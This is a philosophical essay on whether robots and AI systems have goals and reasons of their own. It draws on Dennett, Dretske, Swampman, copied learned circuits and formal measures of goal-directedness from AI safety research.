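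Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that Dennett's view changes what counts as a reason. On the traditional account, a reason is a state inside the agent that causes its action, whereas on the intentional stance, a reason is the best explanation somebody could give of the action. Two observers may then give different reasons for the same action and both be right, provided each predicts the agent's behavior well in the situations that concern them. If so, there may be no single correct answer to what the robot's own reason is.

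### The blue-minimizing robot

A pattern may seem to hold only because nobody has observed enough cases. In 2011 the writer Scott Alexander described an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward and sweeps its camera from side to side. Whenever part of the image is blue enough, it fires the laser at that spot. In a room full of coloured objects, it destroys the blue ones and leaves the rest. An observer would naturally conclude that its goal is to minimize the amount of blue in the world.

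Suppose we use a projector to make a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and never fires at the projector producing it. If we cover the robot's camera with a lens that swaps blue and yellow, it destroys yellow objects, passes by blue ones, and doesn't try to remove the lens. A robot that was minimizing blue, and had any idea what was going on, would not behave this way in either case.

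One could reply that the observer has picked the wrong goal. If somebody holds a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the rest of the room gets cold, but we conclude that the thermostat was regulating the temperature at the sensor, not that it has no goal. Perhaps Alexander's robot is likewise trying to keep blue out of its camera image. That would explain why it shoots at yellow objects when the lens makes them look blue to the camera. But the robot could remove the blue from its image much more easily by turning away from the hologram, and it doesn't do that either. One might then suggest that its goal is to fire at whatever looks blue. This fits everything the robot does, but it only restates the program as a goal.

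Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made this kind of point about behaviour in general. His target was an argument from decision theory, according to which a sufficiently consistent agent acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Some people took this to mean that advanced AI systems would pursue goals. Shah replied that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his reply with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can write down a function that gives the creature a score of 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. In symbols, if $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is what the creature does next,

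$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the creature in fact does } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The creature gets the highest possible score by twitching exactly as it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that being consistent in this sense doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Shah's function is useless as an explanation because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the creature does in every situation. It is at least as long as a complete list of the creature's movements, and we can't use it to predict a movement that isn't on the list. By contrast, "it wants to win at Go" is six words long and applies to positions that nobody has ever seen. So a useful goal hypothesis has to be shorter than a list of the behaviour it covers, and it has to predict what the system will do in situations that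 we didn't use to choose the hypothesis.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to build these requirements into a formal measure. One penalises complicated utility functions. The other, which they adopt, lets utility depend only on chosen features of the world, such as where the can ends up, and not on the system's own movements.

### Ordinary trials and altered trials

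An invented example shows why new situations matter so much. Suppose a can-collecting robot arrives in a sealed case. The goal hypothesis is that it does whatever will get cans into the bin. The rule hypothesis is that it drives a fixed route, closes its hand at one fixed place and opens it at another.

We watch the robot on ten ordinary mornings, and each time it puts the can in the bin. Under both hypotheses, the probability of this result is 0.9 each morning. To update the odds between two hypotheses, we multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities of what we saw under each one. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay the same however many such mornings we watch.

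Then we alter three trials by moving the bin across the room in one, blocking the usual doorway in another, and putting the can on a windowsill in the third. Each time, the can still ends up in the bin. Each result had a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis but only 0.1 under the rule hypothesis, so each trial multiplies the odds in favour of the goal hypothesis by 9, and all three multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Someone who started with even odds should now favour the goal hypothesis by 729 to 1, while someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against it should now give it a probability of about 42 per cent.

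The calculation assumes that the three trials are independent given each hypothesis. Moving the bin a few inches further on three successive days would have been closer to one test than to three. A defender of the rule hypothesis could also cheat by adding three clauses afterwards to cover the bin, the doorway and the windowsill. The amended rule fits all thirteen trials as well as the goal does, but it is longer, and it will probably need a fourth clause if we next put the can in a drawer.

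### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general calculation. They call a system a "device" if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" if we describe it by what it is optimizing. They start by giving each description a probability of one half. Then they calculate how probable the observed moves are if the system is some device or other, which they write as $M_d$, and how probable the moves are if it is some agent or other, $M_g$. By Bayes' rule,

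$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this grid chooses among four moves based only on what is directly in front of it and which move it made last. With six kinds of thing that could be in front and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations, and so about $10^{14}$ different rules that assign one fixed move to each situation. They averaged over these rules and allowed for some randomness. If the triangle has already been in a situation $n$ times and made a certain move in $k$ of them, the device description gives that move a probability of $(k+1)/(n+4)$ the next time. The first time, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that situation, the move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6,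 then 4/7, so a device that repeats itself soon becomes easy to predict.

An agent in this grid is trying to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues computed the best moves from every square. They assumed that the agent makes one of the best moves with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move otherwise. They averaged over all values of $\epsilon$, so that they didn't have to decide beforehand how competent the agent was, and then over the four balloons. Unlike a device, an agent can make different moves in front of the same kind of wall, depending on which way around it is shorter.

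When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured the device description by more than two hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable. The calculation also favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The route was poor, but the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple reaction would explain how the triangle got there.

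In another run the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that a rule of the form "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for its path better than a desire to avoid walls, and the calculation favoured describing the triangle as a device. Alexander's robot seems to be a similar case.

The result depends on which hypotheses the experimenters include. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description fit better if an agent could have only one goal throughout, but the agent description fit much better if agents could occasionally switch goals. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, even though both descriptions predicted its moves badly and the device description did only slightly better.

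The choice of devices matters even more. The devices in the experiment had no map and almost no memory. Suppose any computer program counted as a device, with shorter programs given higher prior probability. Some of these programs would contain a planner and a stored goal. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that can run any agent. The shortest mechanical description of the planning collector would probably be of this kind, since the planner and the entry "can in bin" are part of its mechanism. The goal and the mechanism would then not be rival explanations, because a good description of the mechanism would include the goal.

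### Later measures

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well we can predict a system by assuming it is pursuing a given goal, compared with guessing at random. Suppose a mouse has to go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They consider how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of competence and choose the level that best predicts this mouse, which is 80 per cent. Using that prediction, the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. For someone guessing at random, it is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. Oddly, a mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because its moves would be just as far from random.

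MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives lower scores when the goal is easier to reach. In an experiment on a small grid, they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and an optimal player's score fell. Success is weaker evidence that the player was aiming at anything when there are more ways to succeed. The researchers also warn that their measure applies only to the situations in which the system has been running. They suggest that altering the situation might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work.

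Failure is hard to interpret on any of these measures. A robot that stops at a blocked doorway may lack the goal, or it may have the goal but be unable to plan another route. Rajcic and Søgaard report a proposal by Everitt and colleagues (2025) to first estimate what a system can do and then check whether it uses those abilities for the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may wander just like one looking for nothing. MacDermott and colleagues give both mice a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard think this doesn't show that both mice lack the goal. They also ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same question applies to a sealed can collector, which might be collecting cans, shiny cylinders, or whatever is on that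 day's list.

We can answer some of these questions with further alterations. For example, we can put out a shiny cylinder that isn't a can to learn whether the robot distinguishes the two. But we can always think of two goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every trial so far, and we don't have time to test every possible goal. So I think behavioural tests can support one goal over a particular rival but never identify the goal uniquely. This is a real limit, but scientists face it with most hypotheses. *Math for AI safety* makes a more practical complaint.

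*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, endorses the intentional stance as a useful way to predict AI agents, but notes that the field still lacks definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure them.

### What the tests leave open

Even if we accept odds of 729 to 1 that the sealed robot does whatever gets cans into the bin, we don't know whether anything inside it represents that outcome. It may be a planning collector with the entry "can in bin" in its memory. Or it may contain a very large set of routines whose designer thought of the moved bin, the blocked doorway and the windowsill in advance, as Kirsh imagined. Both machines would have passed the three altered trials. If the robot passed more altered trials, the second machine would become less likely, because its designer would have had to foresee more changes, but we could never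 rule it out.

Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level by responding to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. The intentional stance works very well for it, but we can't infer from that whether the network contains a representation of winning.

We have to look inside a system to find its goal, which is harder when nobody wrote the goal down in a readable form. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common pattern. But their program examined only raw weights, and other methods may find one.

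In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a language model's internal activity while it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model did equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a particular layout. They also put a key in some grids with no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who knew only that the model usually reached the goal square would have missed this.

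Arghal and colleagues could recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, showing the positions of the model and the goal square. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of representation than behaviour alone, but a map that marks the goal square does not by itself represent the square as something to reach. A robot that avoided the square would also need to know where it was. The system may also never use the information that a researcher can recover from it. An engineer can check whether the planning collector uses its stored goal by rewriting that goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. With a trained network, she would first have to find the state that plays the same role.

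## If a designer chose the mechanism, whose reasons explain the behaviour?

Finding which of a robot's internal states stands for a can doesn't show that the state's meaning explains any of the robot's behaviour, since the same voltages would drive the motors whatever they stood for. The American philosopher Fred Dretske compared this problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would still have broken if they had meant something else or nothing.

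Dretske argued that the meaning of an inner state can help explain what a creature does if the creature has learned from its own experience, whereas the meaning of a soprano's words does not help explain why her singing shatters a glass. When an engineer has connected the parts of a machine, the engineer's reasons explain why the parts work together as they do. Dretske's theory has many critics, but it gives a clear argument that a programmed robot has only its designer's reasons.

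### A police dog and a doorbell

Dretske first drew the line in a different place. In his 1985 lecture "Machines and the Mental", he described a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in somebody's suitcase. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby, so in a sense it means that marijuana is nearby, and it makes the tail move. Dretske still denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase. Beckermann (1989) reports in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* that Dretske thought that when a person smells marijuana and wags a finger, the meaning of the person's inner state produces the movement. In the dog, a state with the same meaning produces the movement, but the meaning plays no part. Dretske put machines in the same class as the dog.

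Dretske used a doorbell to show that a meaning could have effects. The bell usually rings only when somebody is at the door, and this correlation gives the ringing its meaning. The correlation also affects behaviour, because people who have experienced it react to the bell differently from people who haven't.

Beckermann replied that the same is true of dogs. He imagined a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. After a while, Hasso runs to the kitchen when he hears the bell. If experiencing a correlation is enough for a meaning to affect behaviour, then meanings affect Hasso's behaviour too, and presumably the police dog's.

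In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske contrasts behaviour that an individual has learned with behaviour that something else, such as an engineer or natural selection, has built in. He no longer contrasts people with animals, and his main example is a laboratory rat.

### How a meaning comes to explain a movement

Dretske starts from the view that a movement is part of something's behaviour only if the movement's main cause lies inside that thing. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a case in which Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm. The arm moves, but Bonnie hasn't done anything. Dretske takes the behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state, C, causes a movement, M. Herbert is behaving when the signal from its finger beam makes the hand close, but not when a visitor squeezes the fingers together.

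On this definition, explaining behaviour means explaining why C causes M, which can be done in two ways. Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door opens. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. This explanation gives the triggering cause, which set off the behaviour at that moment. A visitor would also want to know why anybody had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke. Such an answer gives the structuring cause, which is whatever shaped the system so that this trigger produces this behaviour.

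In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske draws the same distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. He accepts that biological events trigger what people and animals do, but he thinks that if meanings help cause behaviour, they do so as structuring causes.

The next step is to say what a meaning is without assuming that anybody is there to interpret it. Dretske starts from indication, a reliable correlation between two states of affairs. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anyone ever cuts the tree down. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives Dretske's strict version, in which C indicates a condition F only if

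$$P(F \mid C,\ \text{fixed background conditions}) = 1.$$

Indication isn't enough for representation, for two reasons. Indication can't be wrong, since a state C indicates a condition F only when F is the case. One state also usually indicates many things. In a dry region, a wide tree ring may indicate heavy rain as well as good growth. Dretske therefore says that C represents F only when C has the function of indicating F. A state with that function can misrepresent, just as a smoke alarm can fail at its job.

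We still need to explain how a state gets such a function without an engineer to assign it. Suppose a rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and gets food if it presses the lever while the light is on. Some state in the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. At first C has no special effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. After this happens enough times, C causes the rat to press the lever.

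Dretske calls this process recruitment. C came to control the paw because C indicated that the light was on. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained this role. On Dretske's view, recruitment gives C the function of indicating the light, so C now represents the light, and what C means explains why C causes pressing. He regards C as a belief, or at least a primitive one. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies desire with the tendency of such a link to form when the movement produces a certain result, which here is food.

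Lockery and Stich compared this sketch with what neuroscientists knew in the late 1980s. Researchers had long ago found nervous system states that vary with particular stimuli, and sites in the brain and spinal cord that produce particular movements when stimulated. They knew much less about how rewards connect the two, but Lockery and Stich thought Dretske's account fitted the emerging details of conditioning quite well.

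### The thermostat and the finger beam

In an ordinary thermostat, a bent metal strip indicates the temperature and turns on the heating. The engineer connected the strip to the heating because the strip indicates the temperature. So the strip's meaning appears in the structuring explanation, as C's meaning does in the rat's case. But as Lockery and Stich point out, this explanation relies on the engineer's beliefs and goals and leaves them unexplained.

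The same is true of Herbert's finger beam. Its signal goes to the hand rather than the wheels because Connell knew that a broken beam meant something was between the fingers, and he wanted the hand to close on it.

The robot's wiring depends on what Connell believed about the beam's sensor, even if he was wrong. Suppose the sensor had been faulty and given signals at random, but Connell hadn't discovered this. He would still have connected it to the hand. If the sensor had instead worked perfectly but arrived in a box labelled "thermometer", and he had believed the label, he would have left it out. The rat, by contrast, can learn without anyone forming a belief about C. If C had occurred at random, pressing the lever during C would have brought food no more often than pressing at other times, and C would not have gained control of the paw.

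Dretske had a more general reason for refusing to explain a mind in terms of an engineer's beliefs. In an essay that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes, he says that to understand what thought is, we need something like a recipe for it. A recipe meant to tell us what candy is can't list candy as an ingredient. Likewise, a recipe for thought can't list anyone's thoughts, not even another person's. An account of Herbert's beam that starts with Connell's knowledge breaks this rule.

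### Inherited responses

Dretske treats inherited instinct much as he treats engineering, so this isn't an argument that animals have reasons and machines don't. *Making a Thinking Robot* (Grundy, 1991), a Stanford undergraduate thesis that names Dretske as the professor, illustrates the point with a boy called Jed. Jed has inherited an extreme fear of heights, but he has grown up in Iowa and has never been more than a few feet off the ground. On his fifteenth birthday, his parents take him to the top of the Sears Tower in Chicago, where he trembles and feels dizzy.

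Jed's ancestors may well have survived because similar reactions kept them away from long drops. That helps to explain why Jed's body reacts as it does. But nothing that has happened to Jed himself connected the sight of a drop with trembling, so Grundy calls his reaction a reflex and not a real fear. On Dretske's view, the meaning of an inherited state would explain something about Jed's ancestors, whereas a belief's meaning has to explain the behaviour of the individual who has it. (Dennett replies that evolution gave people their purposes in much the same way that engineers give machines theirs.)

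Jed has also learned, from television and his own experience, that falling twenty feet would hurt. If that knowledge makes him step back from the edge of the observation deck, Dretske can count it as one of Jed's own reasons, even if his trembling there is a reflex.

The same division applies among robots. During an internship in 1990, Grundy helped to program a robot called Flakey. Children at the laboratory's family day tried to talk with it, but Grundy was less impressed because he had written many of its routines, including one that kept it a certain distance from a wall. He concluded that Flakey had no representations but could acquire them by learning.

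A robot would need more than simple self-adjustment to have reasons of its own. Grundy had set the wall-following program's numbers by trial and error, but he could have had Flakey count its collisions and adjust the numbers itself. He thought Dretske would class this with habituation, in which a repeated stimulus makes a response stronger or weaker without connecting a new inner sign to the response. More substantial learning would count. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has applied Dretske's ideas to artificial systems that learn from rewards.

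### The argument in numbered premises

Applied to robots, Dretske's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot has a reason of its own for behaving in some way only if the meaning of one of its inner states helps explain the behaviour.
2. The meaning of an inner state helps explain behaviour only if the state came to cause the movement because of what it indicated.
3. In a programmed robot, an inner state causes a movement because the designer believed that the state would indicate something and wanted the robot to move when it did.
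4. If the designer's belief explains the connection, then the connection did not form because of what the state indicated, in the sense that premise 2 requires.
5. Therefore, a programmed robot has no reasons of its own for what it does.

Dennett would reject premise 1, because he thinks reliable prediction is enough. Grundy objects that we can describe even a water tap as believing that we want water and wishing to oblige, though Dennett can answer that this doesn't improve our predictions. But premise 1 is attractive to anyone who wants to know why the robot moved and not just how best to predict it. It also demands fairly little. Ludwig says that when we cite someone's reasons, we explain what they did and also show what was to be said for it from their point of view, whereas premise 1 requires only that the robot's states explain what it did.

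Premise 2 is harder to defend, because human beliefs may not satisfy it. Suppose someone believes that you have insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing. If he is easily angered, he may return the insult, hit you, or start planning to embarrass you publicly. Ludwig argues that such a belief does not regularly cause any particular movement, so it cannot have acquired its meaning by being recruited to cause one. A defender of Dretske could reply that the belief was recruited for a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on other beliefs and desires. Ludwig doubts that rewarding particular movements could produce such a role. Lockery and Stich also conclude that Dretske's account is useful for animal psychology but a poor model of human thought.

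The planning collector's entry "can on desk" makes it drive to the desk when it is looking for cans. If an engineer changes the goal to "cup in sink", the same entry may have no effect, or may make the robot steer its hand round the can. Its effect thus depends on the robot's goal, and in this respect the entry is more like a human belief than the rat's state C is. Yet on Dretske's account the rat may have a reason to press the lever, while the planning collector has no reason to drive to the desk, because it has never learned anything.

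Beckermann thinks flexibility is what matters. If Hasso hears the bell while the living-room door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come back in through the garden door. If he is already in the kitchen, he may only turn round, and if he isn't hungry, he may stay where he is. Beckermann infers that Hasso has come to associate the bell with the fact that there is food in the kitchen, rather than simply learning a movement. Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to a machine that does the same. It would need senses that normally put it into a certain state when there is food in the kitchen, and it would have to learn to enter that state when it heard the bell.

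Another difficulty with premise 2 is that it may be unclear what a learned state indicates. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, gives a more detailed description of the rat's box: when the experimenter closes one switch, the light comes on and a second switch connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich can't see how Dretske would decide which of these C has the function of indicating. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske fails to get representation by combining correlation with function, but thinks the failure suggests how to build a better theory.

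The problem is less serious for designed machines. As Stich says, the thermostat's designer determines what the strip has the function of indicating. Connell's intentions could likewise settle whether Herbert's signal is wrong when a visitor's wrist breaks the beam, though on Dretske's theory the signal's meaning would then explain Herbert's behaviour only through Connell. The theory does allow a learned signal to explain behaviour, but it leaves the signal's meaning uncertain. If a robot had learned to close its hand in an office where only cans ever came between its fingers, we could not ask anyone what its signal was for.

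Premise 3 is plausible for the finger beam, but not for everything Herbert does. When Connell built HOME to give up on failed reaches, he had no belief that a stationary arm would indicate a successful grip. But he decided to keep the routine after he noticed that it also brought back cans, so a defender of the premise could say that his reasons explain why HOME still had that role in the finished robot.

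The planning collector is a more serious exception. Suppose it finds a can on a windowsill for the first time and turns left to drive there. The planner computed that turn from the entry "can on windowsill", the map and the goal; nobody had connected the entry to a left turn. The engineer's beliefs explain why the robot has a planner and why the planner handles entries as it does. They less obviously explain this turn, since the engineer may never have thought about windowsills. Dretske could reply that the engineer wrote general rules so that the robot would respond sensibly to new entries. That seems right, but it makes the designer's contribution much more like a teacher's than like Connell's wiring of the beam.

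Premise 4 assumes that if the designer's reasons explain the connection, the robot's own states can't also explain it. But in the rat's case, too, the experimenter made the lever deliver food only when the light was on because she wanted the rat to respond to the light. It doesn't follow that the rat responds only for her reasons. Dretske needs to say, and can say, that the experimenter merely arranged the correlation, and that the correlation then shaped the rat's behaviour without anyone having to believe in it.

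The candy analogy can't take the place of this reply. In the same essay, Dretske admits that you can make a big cake out of small cakes, although the recipe won't help us understand what a cake is. The result is still a cake. If an engineer could build a thinking robot from her own thoughts, the robot might really think, even though her method wouldn't help us understand what thinking is. So the rule about recipes is a good reason not to start with designed machines when explaining thought, but it doesn't show that designed machines can't have thoughts or reasons.

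### Can a past correlation explain what happens now?

Even in the rat, the recruitment is over by the time the paw moves. Suppose Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell when it is raining instead of when there is food. Beckermann says that the bell now has a different meaning, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen and may be astonished to find his bowl empty. The bell's current meaning seems to have no effect on him. Beckermann concludes that people and dogs respond to the signs themselves, in ways that depend on what they take the signs to mean.

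*It Is What You Think* describes a worry about the brain like the one about the robot's voltages. If that worry is correct, our beliefs are in the same position as the soprano's words.

Dretske replies that his critics are looking for meaning among the triggering causes. The rat's paw moved at noon because the light came on and set off a chain of nerve impulses. But to explain why the light makes this rat press the lever, when it doesn't make an untrained rat do so, we have to mention what C indicated during training. A past event can still explain why something is the way it is now. For example, a house may have no windows on one side because of a tax that the government abolished long before the present owner was born.

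*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics thought this answered the wrong question. They wanted to know how meaning contributes to each particular movement, but Dretske had explained only why a type of state causes one type of movement rather than another. However, people often do want an explanation of a pattern. For example, a visitor who asks why Herbert closes its hand on cans is asking about its general behaviour rather than one particular grip.

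Ludwig's criticism goes deeper. On Dretske's account, C represents F only once C has come to cause a movement because it indicated F. But then C's representing F can't explain why C came to cause the movement, because it didn't represent F until afterwards. If we replace "C represents F" with Dretske's definition, the explanation becomes, in simplified form:

> C causes M because C causes some movement because C indicated F.

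The explanation now includes part of what it was supposed to explain. Ludwig considers the reply that mentioning what C represents at least points to the real explanation, which is the earlier indication. He finds this implausible, and adds that even if it were true, we could just mention the earlier indication and leave representation out.

Ludwig seems right that representation, as Dretske defines it, arises too late to cause the connection. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief, but a smaller one for the contrast between the rat and Herbert. We can still say that the earlier correlation formed the rat's connection directly, while Connell's belief about a correlation formed Herbert's. But we can no longer say that the rat's present belief explains its behaviour while nothing comparable in Herbert explains Herbert's.

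### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to carry on writing his articles. Swampman's inner states have no history of learning, so on Dretske's account it has no beliefs and does nothing for a reason.

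Ludwig asks us to suppose we became convinced that some person, perhaps ourselves, came into existence five minutes ago. He thinks we would still happily explain that person's behaviour by citing reasons. When we ask why someone opened a window, we want an answer like "she was hot and thought the air would help", and we don't seem to be asking about her distant past.

Grundy extends the point by imagining that an accident had replaced him with an exact copy just before he wrote his thesis. Nobody, including the copy, could have detected the change, yet the copy would have meant nothing by what it wrote. Grundy thought this made representation look superfluous, since lacking it made no difference to what the copy could do.

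His reply on Dretske's behalf uses the idea of a function. Suppose anthropologists dig up an object at an ancient village that looks exactly like a modern spoon. It may have been a spoon or a very small shovel. They can't tell which by examining the metal, because its function depends on what people made it for or how they used it. If having a belief likewise depends on a state's function, two physically identical people can differ in whether they have beliefs.

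*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes its defence by changing Swampman's surroundings. If Swampman appeared on a planet whose inhabitants speak a language with a different syntax, or don't resemble humans at all, its skills would not fit its surroundings. We would then find it harder to assume that something that behaves like a thinker must be one.

These replies make it less absurd to deny that Swampman has beliefs, but they don't make it natural. Anthropologists care about a spoon's function because they want to know about the people who used it. When we ask why Swampman stepped out of the path of a bus, we want to know about Swampman, and answering that it had no reason seems to leave something out.

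In the robot version of the story, a storm in a scrapyard happens to assemble an exact copy of Herbert. Nobody designed this copy, so no designer's reasons explain why its beam makes its hand close. On Dretske's account, it still has no reasons of its own, because it has no history of learning. Herbert has no such history either, so on this account Herbert would lack reasons of its own even if it had no designer.

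### Copying a learned circuit

Engineers can easily copy a robot, though they can't make a Swampman. The learning collector is an imagined robot that gets a reward for each can it delivers. At first, its finger beam isn't connected to its hand. Over some weeks, it learns to close its hand when something breaks the beam, because doing so has led to rewards. The manufacturer then copies the circuit into a thousand new robots that have never collected a can.

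Grundy considered this case for Flakey and found it harder than the case of the accidental duplicate. If a craftsman deliberately copies a spoon, the copy is a spoon too, so functions do pass from originals to deliberate copies. His reply to the accidental duplicate would therefore imply that the copied robots have the same representations as the original. But if an engineer can give a circuit a function by copying it from another, it is hard to see why she couldn't do so by designing the circuit herself, in which case Herbert would have representations too.

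Grundy avoided this result by appealing to a thought experiment by John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think he understands the language, but the symbols mean nothing to him. Grundy thought the signals in the copied robot would mean nothing to it either until it started learning for itself. But the original and the copy now follow the same rules with the same circuits. If Searle's argument shows that signals mean nothing to the copy, it presumably shows the same about the original, in which case learning has not given the original's signals meaning.

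Dretske's view of instinct offers a more consistent answer. The copied robots inherited their circuit from the learning collector, much as Jed inherited his fear from his ancestors. The circuit exists because of past correlations that they never experienced. The copies will have reasons of their own only when their own deliveries start to change or maintain the connection.

On this answer, a designer's reasons don't explain a copied robot's behaviour in the way that they explain Herbert's. An engineer who copies the circuit bit by bit need not know that it has anything to do with cans. She copies it because the original sold well and copying is cheap. No one's belief about the beam explains why the new robot's hand closes, so premise 3 of the argument is false of the copy. If the copy's own reasons don't explain its behaviour either, then the choice between "its own reasons or its designer's"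 leaves out the possibility that neither explains it.

It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Suppose the learning collector's body wears out, and an engineer moves its memory into a new body. Most people would probably say the same robot has a new body and has kept what it learned. But if she puts the memory into two new bodies, at least one of them seems to be a new robot, although both have the same relation to the past training. So on Dretske's account, whether a robot closes its hand for a reason of its own could depend on how many other bodies received the same memory.

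### Would the behaviour have been different?

A more recent test avoids some of these problems because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, not on actual history. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that specifies what they do in each situation) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider, so it is not an agent.

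The researchers illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it may slip. There may be cheese on either side. The researchers draw a causal graph with two levels. The lower level shows what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse steps, where it ends up and whether it gets cheese. The upper level shows the mechanisms, such as how slippery the floor is, where the cheese tends to be and what policy the mouse follows. If changing the slipperiness of the floor or the usual place of the cheese would change the mouse's policy, the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the policy. Such arrows are evidence of an agent, and experimenters can look for them by changing one mechanism at a time.

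In a simplified notation, let $e$ stand for the effects that a system's movements have on the world, and let $\pi(e)$ be the policy that the system would follow given those effects. The system adapts if

$$\pi(e) \neq \pi(e') \quad \text{for some pair of possible effects } e \text{ and } e'.$$

(The full method also has to work out which outcomes the system is adapting to bring about.)

To apply this to Herbert, suppose somebody reverses the wires to its finger motor, so that the command to close the hand now opens it. Whenever something breaks the beam, GRAB will send the same command as before and the hand will open, because nothing in Herbert registers the change. But if the motor had worked in reverse while Connell was designing the controller, he would have noticed and made GRAB send the opposite command. Herbert's policy would then have been different, but Connell would have done the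 adapting. Herbert and Connell therefore pass the test as a single system, but Herbert alone does not.

This closely matches Dretske's verdict on the finger beam. Dretske would ask why the signal came to control the hand, and the researchers' test is about what would have led to a different connection. The answer to both questions is Connell's design. In the rat's case, the answer to both is the rat's own learning, because if the lever had delivered food only in the dark, the rat would have learned to press it in the dark.

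The planning collector gives a mixed result. If someone blocks the doorway, it can plan a new route without an engineer's help. But its list of actions and their effects gives holding the can as the effect of closing the hand. If somebody reverses the motor and the list stays the same, it will fail just as Herbert does. To adapt, it would have to revise the list after a few failed grips. So whether it passes depends on which effects we change and how much of its model it can correct.

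To use the test, we have to decide what belongs to the policy and what belongs to the process that changes it, and for some machines there may be more than one reasonable way to do so. A sceptic might say that the planning collector's policy never changes, even at the blocked doorway, because it always follows the rule "run the planner on whatever is in the map", which an engineer wrote. But we could describe the rat in the same way, as following one fixed rule that turns its whole history of lights, presses and food into its next movement, so if this kind of description shows that the planning collector doesn't adapt, it shows that the rat doesn't either.

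The two approaches treat duplicates differently. Swampman would presumably change its behaviour if its actions began to have different effects, as Davidson would have, so it passes the adaptation test as soon as it appears. Each copy of the learning collector also passes, unless the manufacturer has switched its learning off. The original fails the test once its own learning stops, even though Dretske could still explain its grip by what it once learned.

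Under the adaptation test, the planning collector also has some independence that it lacks under Dretske's account, because it can find a way to the bin that no engineer had in mind. But all its adapting serves the entry "can in bin", which the engineer chose.

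## Is a goal given by a designer less the robot's own than one given by evolution?

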